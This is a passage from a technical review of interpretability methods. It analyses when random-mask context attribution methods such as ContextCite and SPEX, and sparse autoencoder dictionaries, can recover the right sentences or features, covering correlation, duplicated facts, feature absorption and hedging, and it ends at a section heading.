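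Group ablation has produced much larger effects for arithmetic. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* built on an earlier finding that 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B carry out addition. It identified the transcoder features that matched these neurons. Removing those features' contributions cut the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. This is good evidence that the model uses the group for addition, but it doesn't show that every feature in the group is necessary or that no other part of the model is involved.

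## Do attributions from random masks avoid the problem?

In mask attribution, unlike probing, researchers choose the design matrix X. Suitable masks make its columns independent, so near-copies in X are no longer a problem. Redundant parts of the input still cause problems through their effect on the model's output.

### Mask, record and fit

Suppose a language model answers a question about a document of 98 sentences, and a researcher wants to know which sentences led to the answer. The basic procedure is:

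1. Draw a random mask z, a list of 98 zeros and ones, in which 1 shows a sentence and 0 hides it.
2. Run the model on the masked document and record a number, such as the log-probability of its original answer.
3. Repeat this n times.
4. Fit a linear model φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ₉₈z₉₈ to the recorded numbers, and report φⱼ as the score of sentence j.

The linear model is called a surrogate. LIME (2016), KernelSHAP (2017) and ContextCite (2024) all use this procedure, with different masks and regressions. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) describes LIME as drawing nearly uniform masks and fitting a sparse regression such as the Lasso. KernelSHAP takes its mask distribution from game theory and fits every coefficient by weighted least squares. ContextCite draws uniform masks and uses the Lasso.

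### Which masks make the columns independent

If all 2⁹⁸ masks are equally likely, each sentence appears with probability 1/2 and the columns are independent. They are also independent if each sentence is drawn separately with some other fixed probability. When the probability is 1/2, setting xⱼ = 2zⱼ − 1 gives each column values of 1 and −1, with mean 0 and variance 1. In the population, the left-hand side of the irrepresentable condition is then zero, and the restricted eigenvalue is as large as it can be. The rows are also independent, and no value is extreme.

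Some masks that look just as random don't have this property. Suppose the researcher first picks how many sentences to show, with every number from 0 to 98 equally likely, and then picks a random set of that size. Any two columns then have a correlation of 1/3, because when one sentence is visible, the others are more likely to be visible too.

KernelSHAP's masks are correlated for a similar reason. It gives the masks that show s of d parts a total weight proportional to

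$$\frac{1}{s(d-s)},\qquad s=1,\dots,d-1,$$

which favours masks that show almost everything or almost nothing. The correlation between any two columns works out as

$$1-\frac{2}{1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{d-1}},$$

or 0.61 for 98 sentences. With constant noise, least squares then needs about 2.6 times as many masks as it would with independent columns to estimate each coefficient equally well. KernelSHAP uses these weights because they make the coefficients equal to Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a part over every order in which the parts could be added.

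Columns that are independent in the population can also be correlated by chance in a small sample. With 32 fair-coin masks, at least one of the 4,753 pairs of sentences usually has columns with a correlation above 0.6.

### ContextCite and faster methods

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) fitted a linear surrogate to the log-odds of the original response, because a linear model can predict values below 0 or above 1, which a probability can't take. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and 32 masks were enough for an accurate surrogate. Two sentences accounted for most of the response. Hiding both had roughly the sum of their separate effects, so the outputs fell into four clusters, one for each combination of keeping or hiding the two sentences.

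This agrees with the theory. The Lasso threshold for independent Gaussian columns is about 21 examples for 2 relevant sentences among 98, and 41 for 4. So 32 masks should be enough only if the response depends on two or three sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of the response by a factor of at least two. In summarisation and question answering, they often found few relevant sentences, even when the context was long.

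A simpler method, leave-one-out, removes each sentence from the full document in turn, which takes 99 runs of the model for 98 sentences. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) made this more than 300 times faster by reusing stored computations, scoring paragraphs before sentences, and substituting a smaller model from the same family. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) instead used masks on a set of training examples to learn how much to rely on each of the model's attention heads. Scoring a new example then needs no masks, and the scores were about as good as those of methods that run many masks for every example. However, the columns of that regression are sums of attention weights, so their correlations again depend on the network. These correlations matter little for scoring sentences, but they would matter for interpreting the heads' coefficients.

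*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates all the leave-one-out values at once, with a number of model evaluations that doesn't depend on the length of the context. It gives each part of the context a weight between 0 (shown) and 1 (hidden) and expands the model's output as a Taylor series in these weights. One gradient gives the first-order term for every part, and derivatives along random directions estimate the higher-order terms. The algorithm directly evaluates the parts whose estimates look least certain.

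The guarantee needs an assumption called stability. Let T⁽ʳ⁾ be the array of order-r Taylor coefficients and ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The output is stable if

$$\|T^{(r)}\|\le\frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}\quad\text{for every } B>0 \text{ and } r\ge1,$$

where α(B) doesn't grow with the number of parts. The algorithm then estimates every value to within εα(4), with any fixed probability of success, using on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε evaluations. Liaw and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for methods that learn about the model only through its outputs, gradients and derivatives along chosen directions.

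Stability is a soft form of sparsity because it implies that the squared leave-one-out effects sum to at most α(4)²/9. At most 1/(9ε²) parts can therefore have an effect larger than εα(4). For ε = 1/16, the limit is 28 parts.

The constants are also so large that, for ε = 1/16, the algorithm as analysed makes more than 4,300 evaluations, so it would save no evaluations on 98 sentences. The only experiment used 12 passages and Llama-3.2-1B. The estimated size of the Taylor coefficients fell over the first four orders, which is consistent with stability. However, Liaw and colleagues call the experiments "extremely minimal" and say that testing all 12 passages directly may be faster.

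### How much can one mask reveal?

Karakaya and Ercetin apply the communication argument from the section on sample sizes to masks, with each masked run, or query, in place of an example. Naming the support takes about k log₂(d/k) bits, which is its entropy.

They define the capacity C as the most information that one output can carry about the coefficients under any mask distribution. Reliable recovery then needs at least about k log₂(d/k)/C queries. The earlier Fano argument limits how often a method can succeed with too few examples. Under their stronger theorem, the probability of error approaches one if the entropy per query stays above C.

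Their main simulation had 12 features, 2 of them relevant. The relevant coefficients were standard normal draws, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. There are 66 pairs of features, so the support has 6.04 bits of entropy. They compared exhaustive search over the pairs, the Lasso and ordinary least squares, keeping the two largest coefficients from each regression. Exhaustive search became reliable with the fewest queries, close to where the estimated information exceeded the entropy. The Lasso needed more, and least squares needed the most. Searching 66 pairs is easy, so there is little reason to use the Lasso for problems this small.

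A weakness of the theory is that it counts information about the sizes of the coefficients as well as about the support. In this simulation, the mask that hides nothing maximises the paper's measure. The output is then the sum of the two coefficients plus noise, which carries 3.83 bits about the coefficients. But the sum has the same distribution whichever two features are relevant, so the output carries no information about the support. The resulting bound of two queries is valid but far too low, since many pairs fit any two outputs exactly.

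This matters more for the paper's positive result, which states that exhaustive search succeeds whenever the entropy per query is below the capacity C. C is a maximum over all mask distributions, while the theorem draws its masks from one distribution, such as fair coins. With 10 fair-coin masks and 46,000 features, 2 of them relevant, the entropy is 30 bits, or 3 bits per query, which is below the capacity of 3.83. But ten masks allow only 1,024 patterns of shown and hidden, so about 45 features share each pattern and no method can tell them apart. Adding masks and features while keeping the entropy at 3 bits per query makes the overlap worse. The published proof is only an outline and doesn't address this case. A correct version would have to use the information that the actual masks give about which features are relevant.

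The proof of the negative result also has a repairable gap. It allows the masks to depend on the unknown support, then drops a non-negative term for the information that such masks would reveal, so the upper bound does not follow. The term is zero if the masks depend only on earlier outputs, as they would in practice.

Another doubtful step is treating the model's curvature (everything the linear surrogate misses) as Gaussian noise. Karakaya and Ercetin say that this gives a lower bound on capacity, but proving recovery impossible requires an upper bound. The same mask also always produces the same error, so a nonlinear method can learn the curvature. In a test with a quadratic term and no random noise, the Lasso and ridge regression (least squares with an l2 penalty) both kept making errors. This shows a failure of linear methods, though the test may have caused some of the errors. Since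 z² = z when z is 0 or 1, part of the quadratic term is linear and changes which coefficients are correct.

Karakaya and Ercetin also use the theory to explain why attributions get worse when an image is cut into smaller segments. With 300 masks, the quality of their attributions fell sharply as the number of segments approached 300. Entropy alone seems unlikely to explain this if the number of relevant segments stays fixed, because choosing 5 segments takes 22 bits with 60 candidates and only 39 bits with 600. The test used ridge regression, which does badly when there are about as many coefficients as observations. The relevant region was a face, though, so the number of relevant segments grew as the segments got smaller.

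### When either of two sentences is enough

Suppose sentences A and B state the same fact, and the model answers correctly if it sees either one. The output is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise:

$$f=z_1+z_2-z_1z_2.$$

Removing only A from the full document doesn't change the answer because B is still there, and vice versa. Leave-one-out therefore scores both zero, although the answer depends entirely on them.

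The linear fit does better. Under fair-coin masks, the coefficient of A is the average output when A is visible minus the average output when it is hidden. The first average is 1 and the second is 1/2, since B is visible half the time, so A and B each get a score of 1/2. This case is also easier than that of near-copies in a probe, where the Lasso might keep either neuron, because both sentences belong in the support and the fit will find both given enough masks.

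However, the scores don't show that either sentence alone is enough. The table compares this case with one where both sentences are necessary (f = z₁z₂).

| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop from hiding A | 0 | 1 |
| Drop from hiding B | 0 | 1 |
| Drop from hiding both | 1 | 1 |
| Linear scores of A and B | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Variance explained by the linear fit | 2/3 | 2/3 |

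The linear scores shrink quickly as the number of copies grows. If m sentences state the fact, fair-coin masks give each a score of 1/2^(m−1), because a sentence makes a difference only when all the other copies are hidden. With five copies, each score is 1/16 and the total is only 5/16, whereas each Shapley value would be 1/5. The "true" coefficients therefore depend on the mask distribution as well as the model. Five copies also require a larger sample, because each mask has only a 1 in 32 chance of hiding them all. With 32 masks, there is a 36% chance that none does, in which case every output is 1 and every score is zero.

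Repeated facts are common in real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that 19.5% of the questions they tested from a long-document benchmark relied on a fact that also appeared outside the annotated location. They then tested four models on inputs chosen to contain such copies. For each model, between 41% and 56% of the correct answers survived when the researchers hid the annotated location, but not when they hid every copy. Each percentage is based on only 25 to 32 answers.

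Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite with 128 masks on one of the models. When a fact had copies, the annotated passage scored about a third of what it did when the fact appeared only once, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together scored about as much as a single passage with no copies, so the method was splitting the credit among them. They suggest hiding all the copies together, which amounts to treating them as one candidate feature, but add that even this can't show which copy the model used.

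A model's memory can act as another copy, and no mask can hide it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether attribution scores could distinguish claims drawn from the supplied passages from those the model already knew. On Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite with 64 masks had an AUC of 0.507 and leave-one-out had 0.541, where 0.5 is chance. The paper's explanation is that the model can often produce the same claim from other passages or memory, so removing a passage has little effect. If the model would answer correctly with an empty document, f is always 1 and every score is zero.

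The right score for a duplicate depends on how the score will be used. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proposes RISE, which credits a passage only for information that the rest of the context doesn't contain. By that standard, A and B should both score zero. This suits a researcher who wants to know which sentences can safely be cut one at a time, but someone looking for the origin of a false claim would want both sentences ranked near the top.

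### Recovering the interactions

The difference between the two columns of the table lies in the product of the masks. In terms of x₁ and x₂, which are 1 for a visible sentence and −1 for a hidden one,

$$z_1+z_2-z_1z_2=\tfrac34+\tfrac14x_1+\tfrac14x_2-\tfrac14x_1x_2,\qquad z_1z_2=\tfrac14+\tfrac14x_1+\tfrac14x_2+\tfrac14x_1x_2.$$

The product term's coefficient is negative when either sentence is enough and positive when both are needed. Under fair-coin masks, each product is uncorrelated with every single-sentence column and every other product, so a researcher can add products to the design matrix as candidate features without bringing back the correlation problem.

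With 98 sentences, there are 4,753 pairs and about 72 million interactions of up to five sentences. If 10 terms are relevant, including these interactions instead of only single sentences raises k log(d/k) only from 23 to 158, but an ordinary Lasso would be difficult to fit because it would have to process 72 million columns.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid listing the interactions by designing the masks:

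1. They choose masks that sort all possible interactions into 256 groups and measure the sum of the coefficients in each group. If few interactions matter, many groups contain only one large coefficient.
2. They repeat the measurements after flipping certain parts of every mask between shown and hidden. This reverses the sign of a coefficient if its interaction includes an odd number of the flipped parts.
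3. The pattern of signs identifies the interaction. The flips follow an error-correcting code, so the method can tolerate some wrong signs.

SPEX handles inputs with about 1,000 parts, and it predicted the model's outputs on masked inputs up to 20% better than methods that score parts separately. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 parts, hundreds of times more than ContextCite's 32.

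ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs because it assumes that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that when three parts have an important interaction, some pairs of them usually do too. In tests on sentiment classification and image captioning, more than 80% of the subsets formed by removing one part from an important interaction were also important. The method fits boosted decision trees to the outputs of uniform masks and extracts the interactions from the trees. With the largest budget used in the main experiments, 98 sentences would take about 5,200 runs. As masks were added, ProxySPEX's accuracy kept improving, while the Lasso's levelled off, as it must when interactions matter.

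The earlier example fits the hierarchy because both sentences have scores of their own. But suppose A and B contradict each other and the model answers only when exactly one of them is present. Then f = (1 − x₁x₂)/2, which has a product term and no single terms. A linear fit gives both sentences a score of zero, and a decision tree gains nothing by splitting on either one first.

### Inputs that nobody would write

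Random masks make the columns independent, but they also produce strange inputs. Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Hiding only "never" reverses its meaning, and hiding half the words at random usually leaves a fragment that no reviewer would write. The surrogate describes the model's responses to such fragments, which may differ from its responses to whole sentences.

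With 98 sentences, a fair-coin mask shows between 39 and 59 of them about 95% of the time, so the fit almost never includes anything close to the full document. KernelSHAP puts more weight on nearly empty and nearly full documents, with about 20% on masks that show or hide exactly one sentence.

How the text is hidden can also matter. ContextCite deletes it, SPEX replaces it with a mask token, and Yuan and colleagues cover lines of a page with grey boxes. Liaw and colleagues reduce the model's attention to the text, and note that there is no agreed way to do this. As a check, Yuan and colleagues hid random lines with the same total area as the relevant ones, and this changed between 3.7% and 10.1% of the answers. That suggests the boxes themselves did limited harm, but they covered far less of the input than fair-coin masks do.

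A researcher can keep the inputs more natural by showing each sentence with probability 0.95, which hides about 5 of the 98 at a time and leaves the columns independent. But each column then varies less, so estimating a coefficient equally well takes about five times as many masks if the noise stays the same. Two copies of a fact are also both hidden in only 1 mask in 400, compared with 1 in 4 under fair coins, so their scores fall from 1/2 to 1/20 each, close to the zeros that leave-one-out would give.

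## When can an activation be decomposed into the right dictionary features?

Researchers can randomise masks, but they have no such control over a dictionary. In dictionary decomposition, the problem is to find a sparse f for a single activation vector h:

$$h=Wf+\text{error},\qquad \|f\|_0\le k.$$

As before, the columns of W are the dictionary directions, here scaled to length one. The code f is the vector of their strengths. If the layer has 4,096 coordinates and the dictionary has 65,536 directions, there are 16 unknown strengths for every equation. Infinitely many codes then reproduce h exactly, and we need a sparsity requirement to single one out.

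### If the dictionary is known

Suppose W is known and there is no error. As in regression, two k-sparse codes can produce the same h only if their difference, which uses at most 2k directions, produces the zero vector. The code is therefore unique if no set of 2k directions is linearly dependent, which means the dictionary's spark, the size of its smallest dependent set, is above 2k. Any 4,097 vectors in 4,096 dimensions are dependent, so k can be at most 2,048, and random directions reach that limit. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) applies the same condition to classifiers. It proves, under its assumptions, that if the true projection has a spark above 2k, the trained encoder's projection does too, and the k-sparse code is unique.

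Computing the spark of a large dictionary is intractable, so the usual guarantee relies on the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two directions. Suppose some set of directions cancels to zero. Scale the coefficients so that the largest is 1, and take the inner product of the sum with that direction. The direction itself contributes 1, and each of the others can offset at most μ, so there must be at least 1/μ others. A dependent set therefore has at least 1 + 1/μ members, and a code with k active features is unique whenever

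$$k<\frac12\left(1+\frac1\mu\right).$$

Below this limit, minimising the l1 norm of the code also finds it, so nobody has to search through subsets.

The coherence can't be made arbitrarily small when there are more directions than dimensions. For d directions in n dimensions, the Welch bound is

$$\mu\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{d-n}{n(d-1)}},$$

which is 0.015 for 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions.

| 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions | Coherence | Active features the guarantee covers |
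|---|---|---|
| As spread out as the Welch bound allows | 0.015 | 33 |
| Random | About 0.10 | 5 |
| One pair with a cosine of 0.5 | At least 0.5 | 1 |

A coherence of 0.5 can make the decomposition ambiguous even with two active features. If three directions lie in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the middle one equals the sum of the outer two, so an activation along it could mean one active feature or two others. But coherence depends only on the worst pair. If one pair has a cosine of 0.5 and every other pair is at the Welch bound, applying the cancelling argument to each direction separately still covers 17 active features.

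Average-case results allow many more active features. The earlier Lasso threshold for independent Gaussian columns also applies to a random dictionary. With n = 4,096 coordinates, it allows about 176 active features if they are strong enough, compared with 5 under the coherence guarantee. The worst-case argument assumes that every overlap is as large as the largest and that their effects all add up. In a random dictionary, overlaps have random signs, so their effects mostly cancel. The coherence threshold is a sufficient condition for uniqueness, and sparse codes well above it are often unique too, although *Sparse but Wrong* describes them as unique only below it.

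However, neither the dictionary nor the set of active features is random in a language model. On the token "Canada", a model might activate "country" and "North America" together, and those directions may well be closer together than two random ones. So the average-case figure is probably too optimistic and the worst-case figure too pessimistic, but nobody knows by how much.

### Learning the dictionary

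Researchers have to learn W from activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder. The SAE computes a code and a reconstruction in two steps:

$$f=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat h=Wf+b.$$

The encoder is a linear map followed by a function σ that sets most entries to zero, and the decoder W is the dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖², and the main versions differ in how they enforce sparsity:

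- **An l1 penalty** adds λ Σ f_j‖w_j‖ to the loss. The length ‖w_j‖ stops the SAE from evading the charge by halving its activations and doubling its directions. As in the Lasso, the penalty shrinks the activations of features that really are present.
- **TopK** adds no penalty. It keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero.
- **BatchTopK** applies the same rule to a whole batch, so some inputs can have more active features than others.
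- **JumpReLU** sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold.

An SAE's L0 is the average number of features active per input. TopK and BatchTopK set it directly, whereas the l1 penalty controls it only through λ.

An SAE can at best recover the true directions in some arbitrary order and scale. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, also allow for feature splitting, in which several learned directions share the work of one true direction. They call the true directions identifiable if every other permitted dictionary that reproduces the data exactly is the same up to reordering, rescaling and splitting, with a small tolerance. Their generative model treats each activation as a combination of true directions with non-negative strengths, and it is identifiable under these conditions:

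1. Each activation contains at most a fixed number of features.
2. A feature's average strength, when it is active, is not negligible.
3. The true directions are nearly perpendicular.
4. For any two features, the share of one feature's active examples on which the other is also active is far below 1/√d, where d is the number of true features.

The last condition is the hardest to accept. With 65,536 true features, 1/√d is about 0.4%. Two features that fire independently violate the condition if one of them fires on 1% of tokens, because it will then be present on 1% of the other's examples. If a feature fires only when another does, the other is present on 100% of its examples. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, the recovery rate fell sharply as the largest of these shares approached 1/√d, so the condition matters in practice and not only for the proof.

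### What the recovery proof covers

Identifiability means that the data determine the right features, but training may still fail to find them. Chen and colleagues also prove that one training method finds them, which they believe is the first such proof for an SAE algorithm. The method controls sparsity through bias adaptation rather than an l1 penalty or TopK. It lowers a neuron's bias when the neuron fires more often than a target rate and raises it when the neuron almost never fires.

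The theorem concerns a simplified version in which the biases stay fixed at a negative value and only the weights change. Roughly, it works as follows:

1. Training starts with so many random neurons that, for each true feature, at least one neuron happens to point unusually close to it.
2. The negative bias keeps this neuron silent on most inputs, so the feature is overrepresented among the inputs on which it fires.
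3. The gradient adds up those inputs. Each one with the feature contributes the feature's direction, while the other directions vary and largely cancel.
4. The neuron's weights turn towards the feature, and the next step repeats this with a cleaner set of inputs.

In the third step, if a second feature is present whenever the first is, its direction doesn't cancel, and the neuron learns a mixture of the two.

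The proof also assumes that the entries of the true directions are independent Gaussian draws, and it scales down the SAE's output so far that no neuron affects another. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the second simplification makes the required width much too large. If a neuron should fire on a fraction p of inputs and each input has s equally strong features, the theorem requires about (1/p)^s neurons per true feature. With p = 1% and s = 3, that is a million neurons per feature, whereas their simulations used at most three. With 100 active features, it would be 10²⁰⁰. The theorem is therefore evidence that feature recovery is possible in principle, but it doesn't show that any SAE researchers now use recovers the true features.

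The practical version, which the proof does not cover, divides the neurons into groups with different target rates, because a neuron tends to learn features that occur somewhat less often than its own rate. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it matched TopK's balance of sparsity and reconstruction error and beat the l1 penalty.

### When one feature implies another

Whenever the word "short" appears, so does a word starting with S. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) built a toy model of this kind of hierarchy in *A is for Absorption*. The parent feature ("starts with S") fires on 25% of inputs, and the child ("short") fires on 5%, always together with the parent. Their directions a and b are perpendicular, every active feature has strength 1, and there is no noise.

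An SAE can represent these inputs with the true directions, a and b. It can also use a and a + b, with the S feature switched off whenever the word is "short".

| Input | Share of inputs | Active with a and b | Active with a and a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another S word | 20% | a | a |
| "short" | 5% | a, b | a + b |
| Neither | 75% | None | None |
| Average number active | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both dictionaries reproduce every input exactly, so reconstruction error can't separate them, and the sparsity term favours the wrong one. An l1 penalty also favours the wrong one. The direction a + b has length √2, so it contributes 0.05 × 1.41 to the penalty, and the total falls from 0.30 to 0.27. (The proof in the paper leaves out the length and gets 0.25.) More data can't change this, because b never appears without a. Calling b the "true" direction arguably takes information from outside the activations,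 such as how later layers use it.

Trained SAEs learned a + b, an effect Chanin and colleagues named feature absorption. When the same features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. All the true directions in this model are perpendicular, so the coherence is zero and anyone who knew the dictionary could recover any code. The failure comes entirely from learning the dictionary on features that fire together.

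Absorption also occurs in language models. In an SAE from the Gemma Scope collection, one feature looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A feature for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the S direction as the main feature's was, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the S direction. Ablating the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but ablating it after removing its S component had no significant effect. So the model was using the S information carried by the "short" feature.

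The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate rose with both width and sparsity. Their measure is conservative because it counts a case only when none of the main features activate and a single other feature dominates. Because of absorption, a list of features selected for "starts with S" misses some S words arbitrarily, and covering them could take one extra feature per word.

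A strong enough penalty can also make the opposite error, dropping the children and keeping only what they share. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, which is confusing. Suppose k children of one parent are active, and each has its own component of length α on top of the shared direction. Using only the shared direction costs kα² in error plus one charge of λ, while coding each child separately costs kλ. The shared direction is cheaper when

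$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}.$$

With three active children and α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.375. In synthetic tests, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings.

Several proposed remedies build the hierarchy into the SAE. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) argue that requiring a child feature to fire only when its parent does isn't enough, so they add a condition on how the two features jointly reconstruct the activation. They report that their method finds many more parent-child pairs than existing SAEs and stays competitive on several standard benchmarks.

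### When the dictionary is too narrow

Making an SAE narrower reduces absorption but causes a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (*Feature Hedging*, 2025) trained an SAE with a single dictionary feature on a parent and child like those above. The parent fired on 25% of inputs and the child on a fifth of those. Ideally the SAE would learn the parent and ignore the child.

The trained SAE learned a mixture of the parent direction a and the child direction b, with about a quarter as much of b as of a. This is close to the best single direction. If the encoder and decoder share one direction, the squared error is lowest when that direction is the first principal component of the activations (without subtracting the mean), which here is proportional to a + 0.24b and lowers the average squared error from 0.05 to 0.038. A stronger l1 penalty doesn't prevent this mixing, because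 adding some of b to the direction never makes the feature fire on more inputs.

This mixing, called feature hedging, can happen whenever the features are correlated, even without a hierarchy. If the missing feature tends to fire when the learned one doesn't, the SAE mixes a negative amount of the missing feature into the learned direction. If the two are independent, the learned direction is correct, although the decoder's bias absorbs some of the missing feature.

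The researchers measured hedging in language models by adding 64 new features to a trained SAE and continuing training. If the old features had been hedging, they should lose the components that the new ones represent. The old directions shifted towards the new ones by more than chance would explain at every width from 128 to 65,536, and the shift was far larger at widths of 4,096 and below. In one case, the new feature represented CSS links in web pages, and the existing feature that lost the most to it represented "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use.

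Matryoshka SAEs require the first few hundred features to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first few thousand, and so on. This discourages absorption, since a gap in a general feature would hurt the early reconstructions. But each early group is a very narrow SAE, which causes hedging. Absorption subtracts some of the child feature from the parent feature's encoder, while hedging adds some. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried to balance the two by giving the early reconstructions less weight. In a toy model with three child features, a weight of 0.25 made the errors almost cancel. On Gemma-2-2B, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step towards the smaller groups improved results on several benchmarks. Chanin and colleagues don't expect any single weight to work for all features.

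### When too few features may be active

An SAE limited to too few active features learns incorrect directions, even if its dictionary has the right number of them. The toy model in *Sparse but Wrong* has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. An SAE allowed 11 active features learned all 50. When limited to 5, the SAE mixed correlated features and had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct dictionary and the same limit.

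The correct dictionary can describe only 5 of the 11 active features, whereas mixed directions also capture part of the features that usually occur with those 5. The paper proves that when the SAE's L0 is below the true L0, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. SAEs are usually compared by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but this result undermines that comparison, since in this case it would lead us to reject the perfect SAE.

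Too high a limit also causes mixing, but many features remain unmixed. Lowering the limit from 20 to 11 during training still gave the right features, while raising it from 2 to 11 left many wrong ones. Starting with a high limit therefore seems safer.

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so the paper proposes a proxy, the average absolute cosine between pairs of learned directions. Directions that mix features share components, so they overlap more. In the toy model, the average was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. Probes using 16 features also worked best at an L0 of about 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

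The evidence for an L0 of 200 is only suggestive. The curve for one Gemma layer was nearly flat over a wide range, and *A is for Absorption* had found the cleanest first-letter features at an L0 of 25 to 100, though the best value varied by letter. The right L0 may differ between features, so a single value could be too low for some and too high for others.

If preventing mixing takes an L0 of 200, that is too high for either decoding result to guarantee the right code. For 32,768 directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream, the coherence guarantee covers at most 25 active features, and the Lasso threshold for random dictionaries is about 105. The code might still be unique, but these theorems wouldn't show that the Lasso finds it.

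### Different seeds, different features

Training the same SAE twice from different random starting weights is an easy way to test whether the data determine its features. In the earlier transcoder experiment, only 2% to 30% of features had a close match, depending on width. Chen and colleagues compared three runs of each method on Qwen2.5-1.5B and counted how many features had a close match in every other run. TopK was the least consistent. The l1 penalty was more consistent than bias adaptation in three of four comparisons, despite its worse reconstruction. These comparisons cover only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of features by peak activation or a related score, so they provide little evidence about the rest.

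Two SAEs with similar dictionaries can still assign different codes to the same activation. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, every sparse, continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different features on some inputs. Nearly parallel directions illustrate the problem. If two directions have a cosine of 0.97, replacing one with the other leaves an error of only 6% of that feature's squared strength. SAEs never reconstruct perfectly, so an error of that size can go unnoticed.

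Their positive result relaxes the restricted isometry property from the section on correlation. In symbols, the original property requires that, for every sparse vector v,

$$(1-\delta)\|v\|^2\le\|Wv\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|v\|^2.$$

Nobody can check this for every set of directions, so Nelson and colleagues require it only for sets formed by combining the active features of two codes that actually occur. To see why this helps, suppose that two codes f and f′ both reconstruct h to within ε, and that their combined active features form such a set. Their reconstructions are then at most 2ε apart, so

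$$\|f-f'\|\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}.$$

With δ = 0.5, the codes differ by at most 2.8ε. If the set includes a pair with a cosine of 0.97, δ is at least 0.97 and the bound is at least 11.5ε. A researcher can measure δ on a trained SAE, which makes this condition much more practical than the spark or the original property.

To make the dictionary itself stable, they also assume that the active sets vary enough that no two features always fire together. A strict hierarchy breaks this assumption because any two inputs that share the child also share the parent. After absorption, the merged feature fires alone, so the SAE's codes can satisfy the assumption even though the true codes violate it.

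Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence than disagreement, because absorption lowers the loss whatever the starting weights, so every run may converge on the same merged direction. Nelson and colleagues define identifiability as agreement between runs and say that this is only a prerequisite for finding true features. Their modified SAEs had lower reconstruction error and better stability than standard TopK. One of their changes allows negative strengths. Standard SAEs often learn both a direction and its near-opposite, and such a pair has a coherence close to 1.

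### What a one-pass encoder misses

Even with a perfect dictionary, an SAE may compute the wrong code, because it scores every feature in one pass. If the encoder uses the dictionary directions themselves, the score of feature j is

$$w_j^{\top}h=f_j+\sum_{i\ne j}f_i\,w_j^{\top}w_i,$$

where the sum is interference from the other active features. This is the correlation ranking from earlier sections, applied to one activation vector.

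Suppose 100 features with strength 1 are active in a random dictionary of 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions. The interference in each feature's score has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. If one more feature is active at strength 0.5, about 45 inactive features will typically score higher by chance. A TopK encoder that keeps 101 features would therefore usually leave it out.

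Full sparse inference avoids much of this by working in steps. Orthogonal matching pursuit, for example, is closely related to forward stepwise selection and scores each new direction against the unexplained part of h. Once it has accounted for the 100 strong features, their interference is gone and the weak one stands out. This takes many passes for every token, which is why SAEs use a single learned map instead.

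A trained encoder can partly compensate by using weights that differ from the dictionary directions. But the best correction depends on which other features are active, and the encoder must use one linear map for every combination. Nelson and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Gregor and LeCun, who needed a specialised recurrent network to imitate a sparse solver well, even when training it on the solver's answers.

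The choice of encoder can also affect which dictionary the SAE learns. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes toy studies in which ordinary SAEs learned the right directions under favourable conditions but failed when features formed a hierarchy. In one of them, an encoder based on matching pursuit captured hierarchical structure that ordinary SAEs missed. However, using a better solver after training can't undo absorption. If the dictionary has learned a for "starts with S" and a + b for "short", the sparsest exact code for "short" uses only the a + b feature and leaves "starts with S" inactive.

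## Which error guarantees survive correlated activations?

The support recovery theorems guarantee a perfectly correct list, but only under conditions that activations may well violate and that nobody can check directly. Other procedures allow errors in the list but limit how many to expect, or they measure the uncertainty of one coefficient at a time.

### Stability selection

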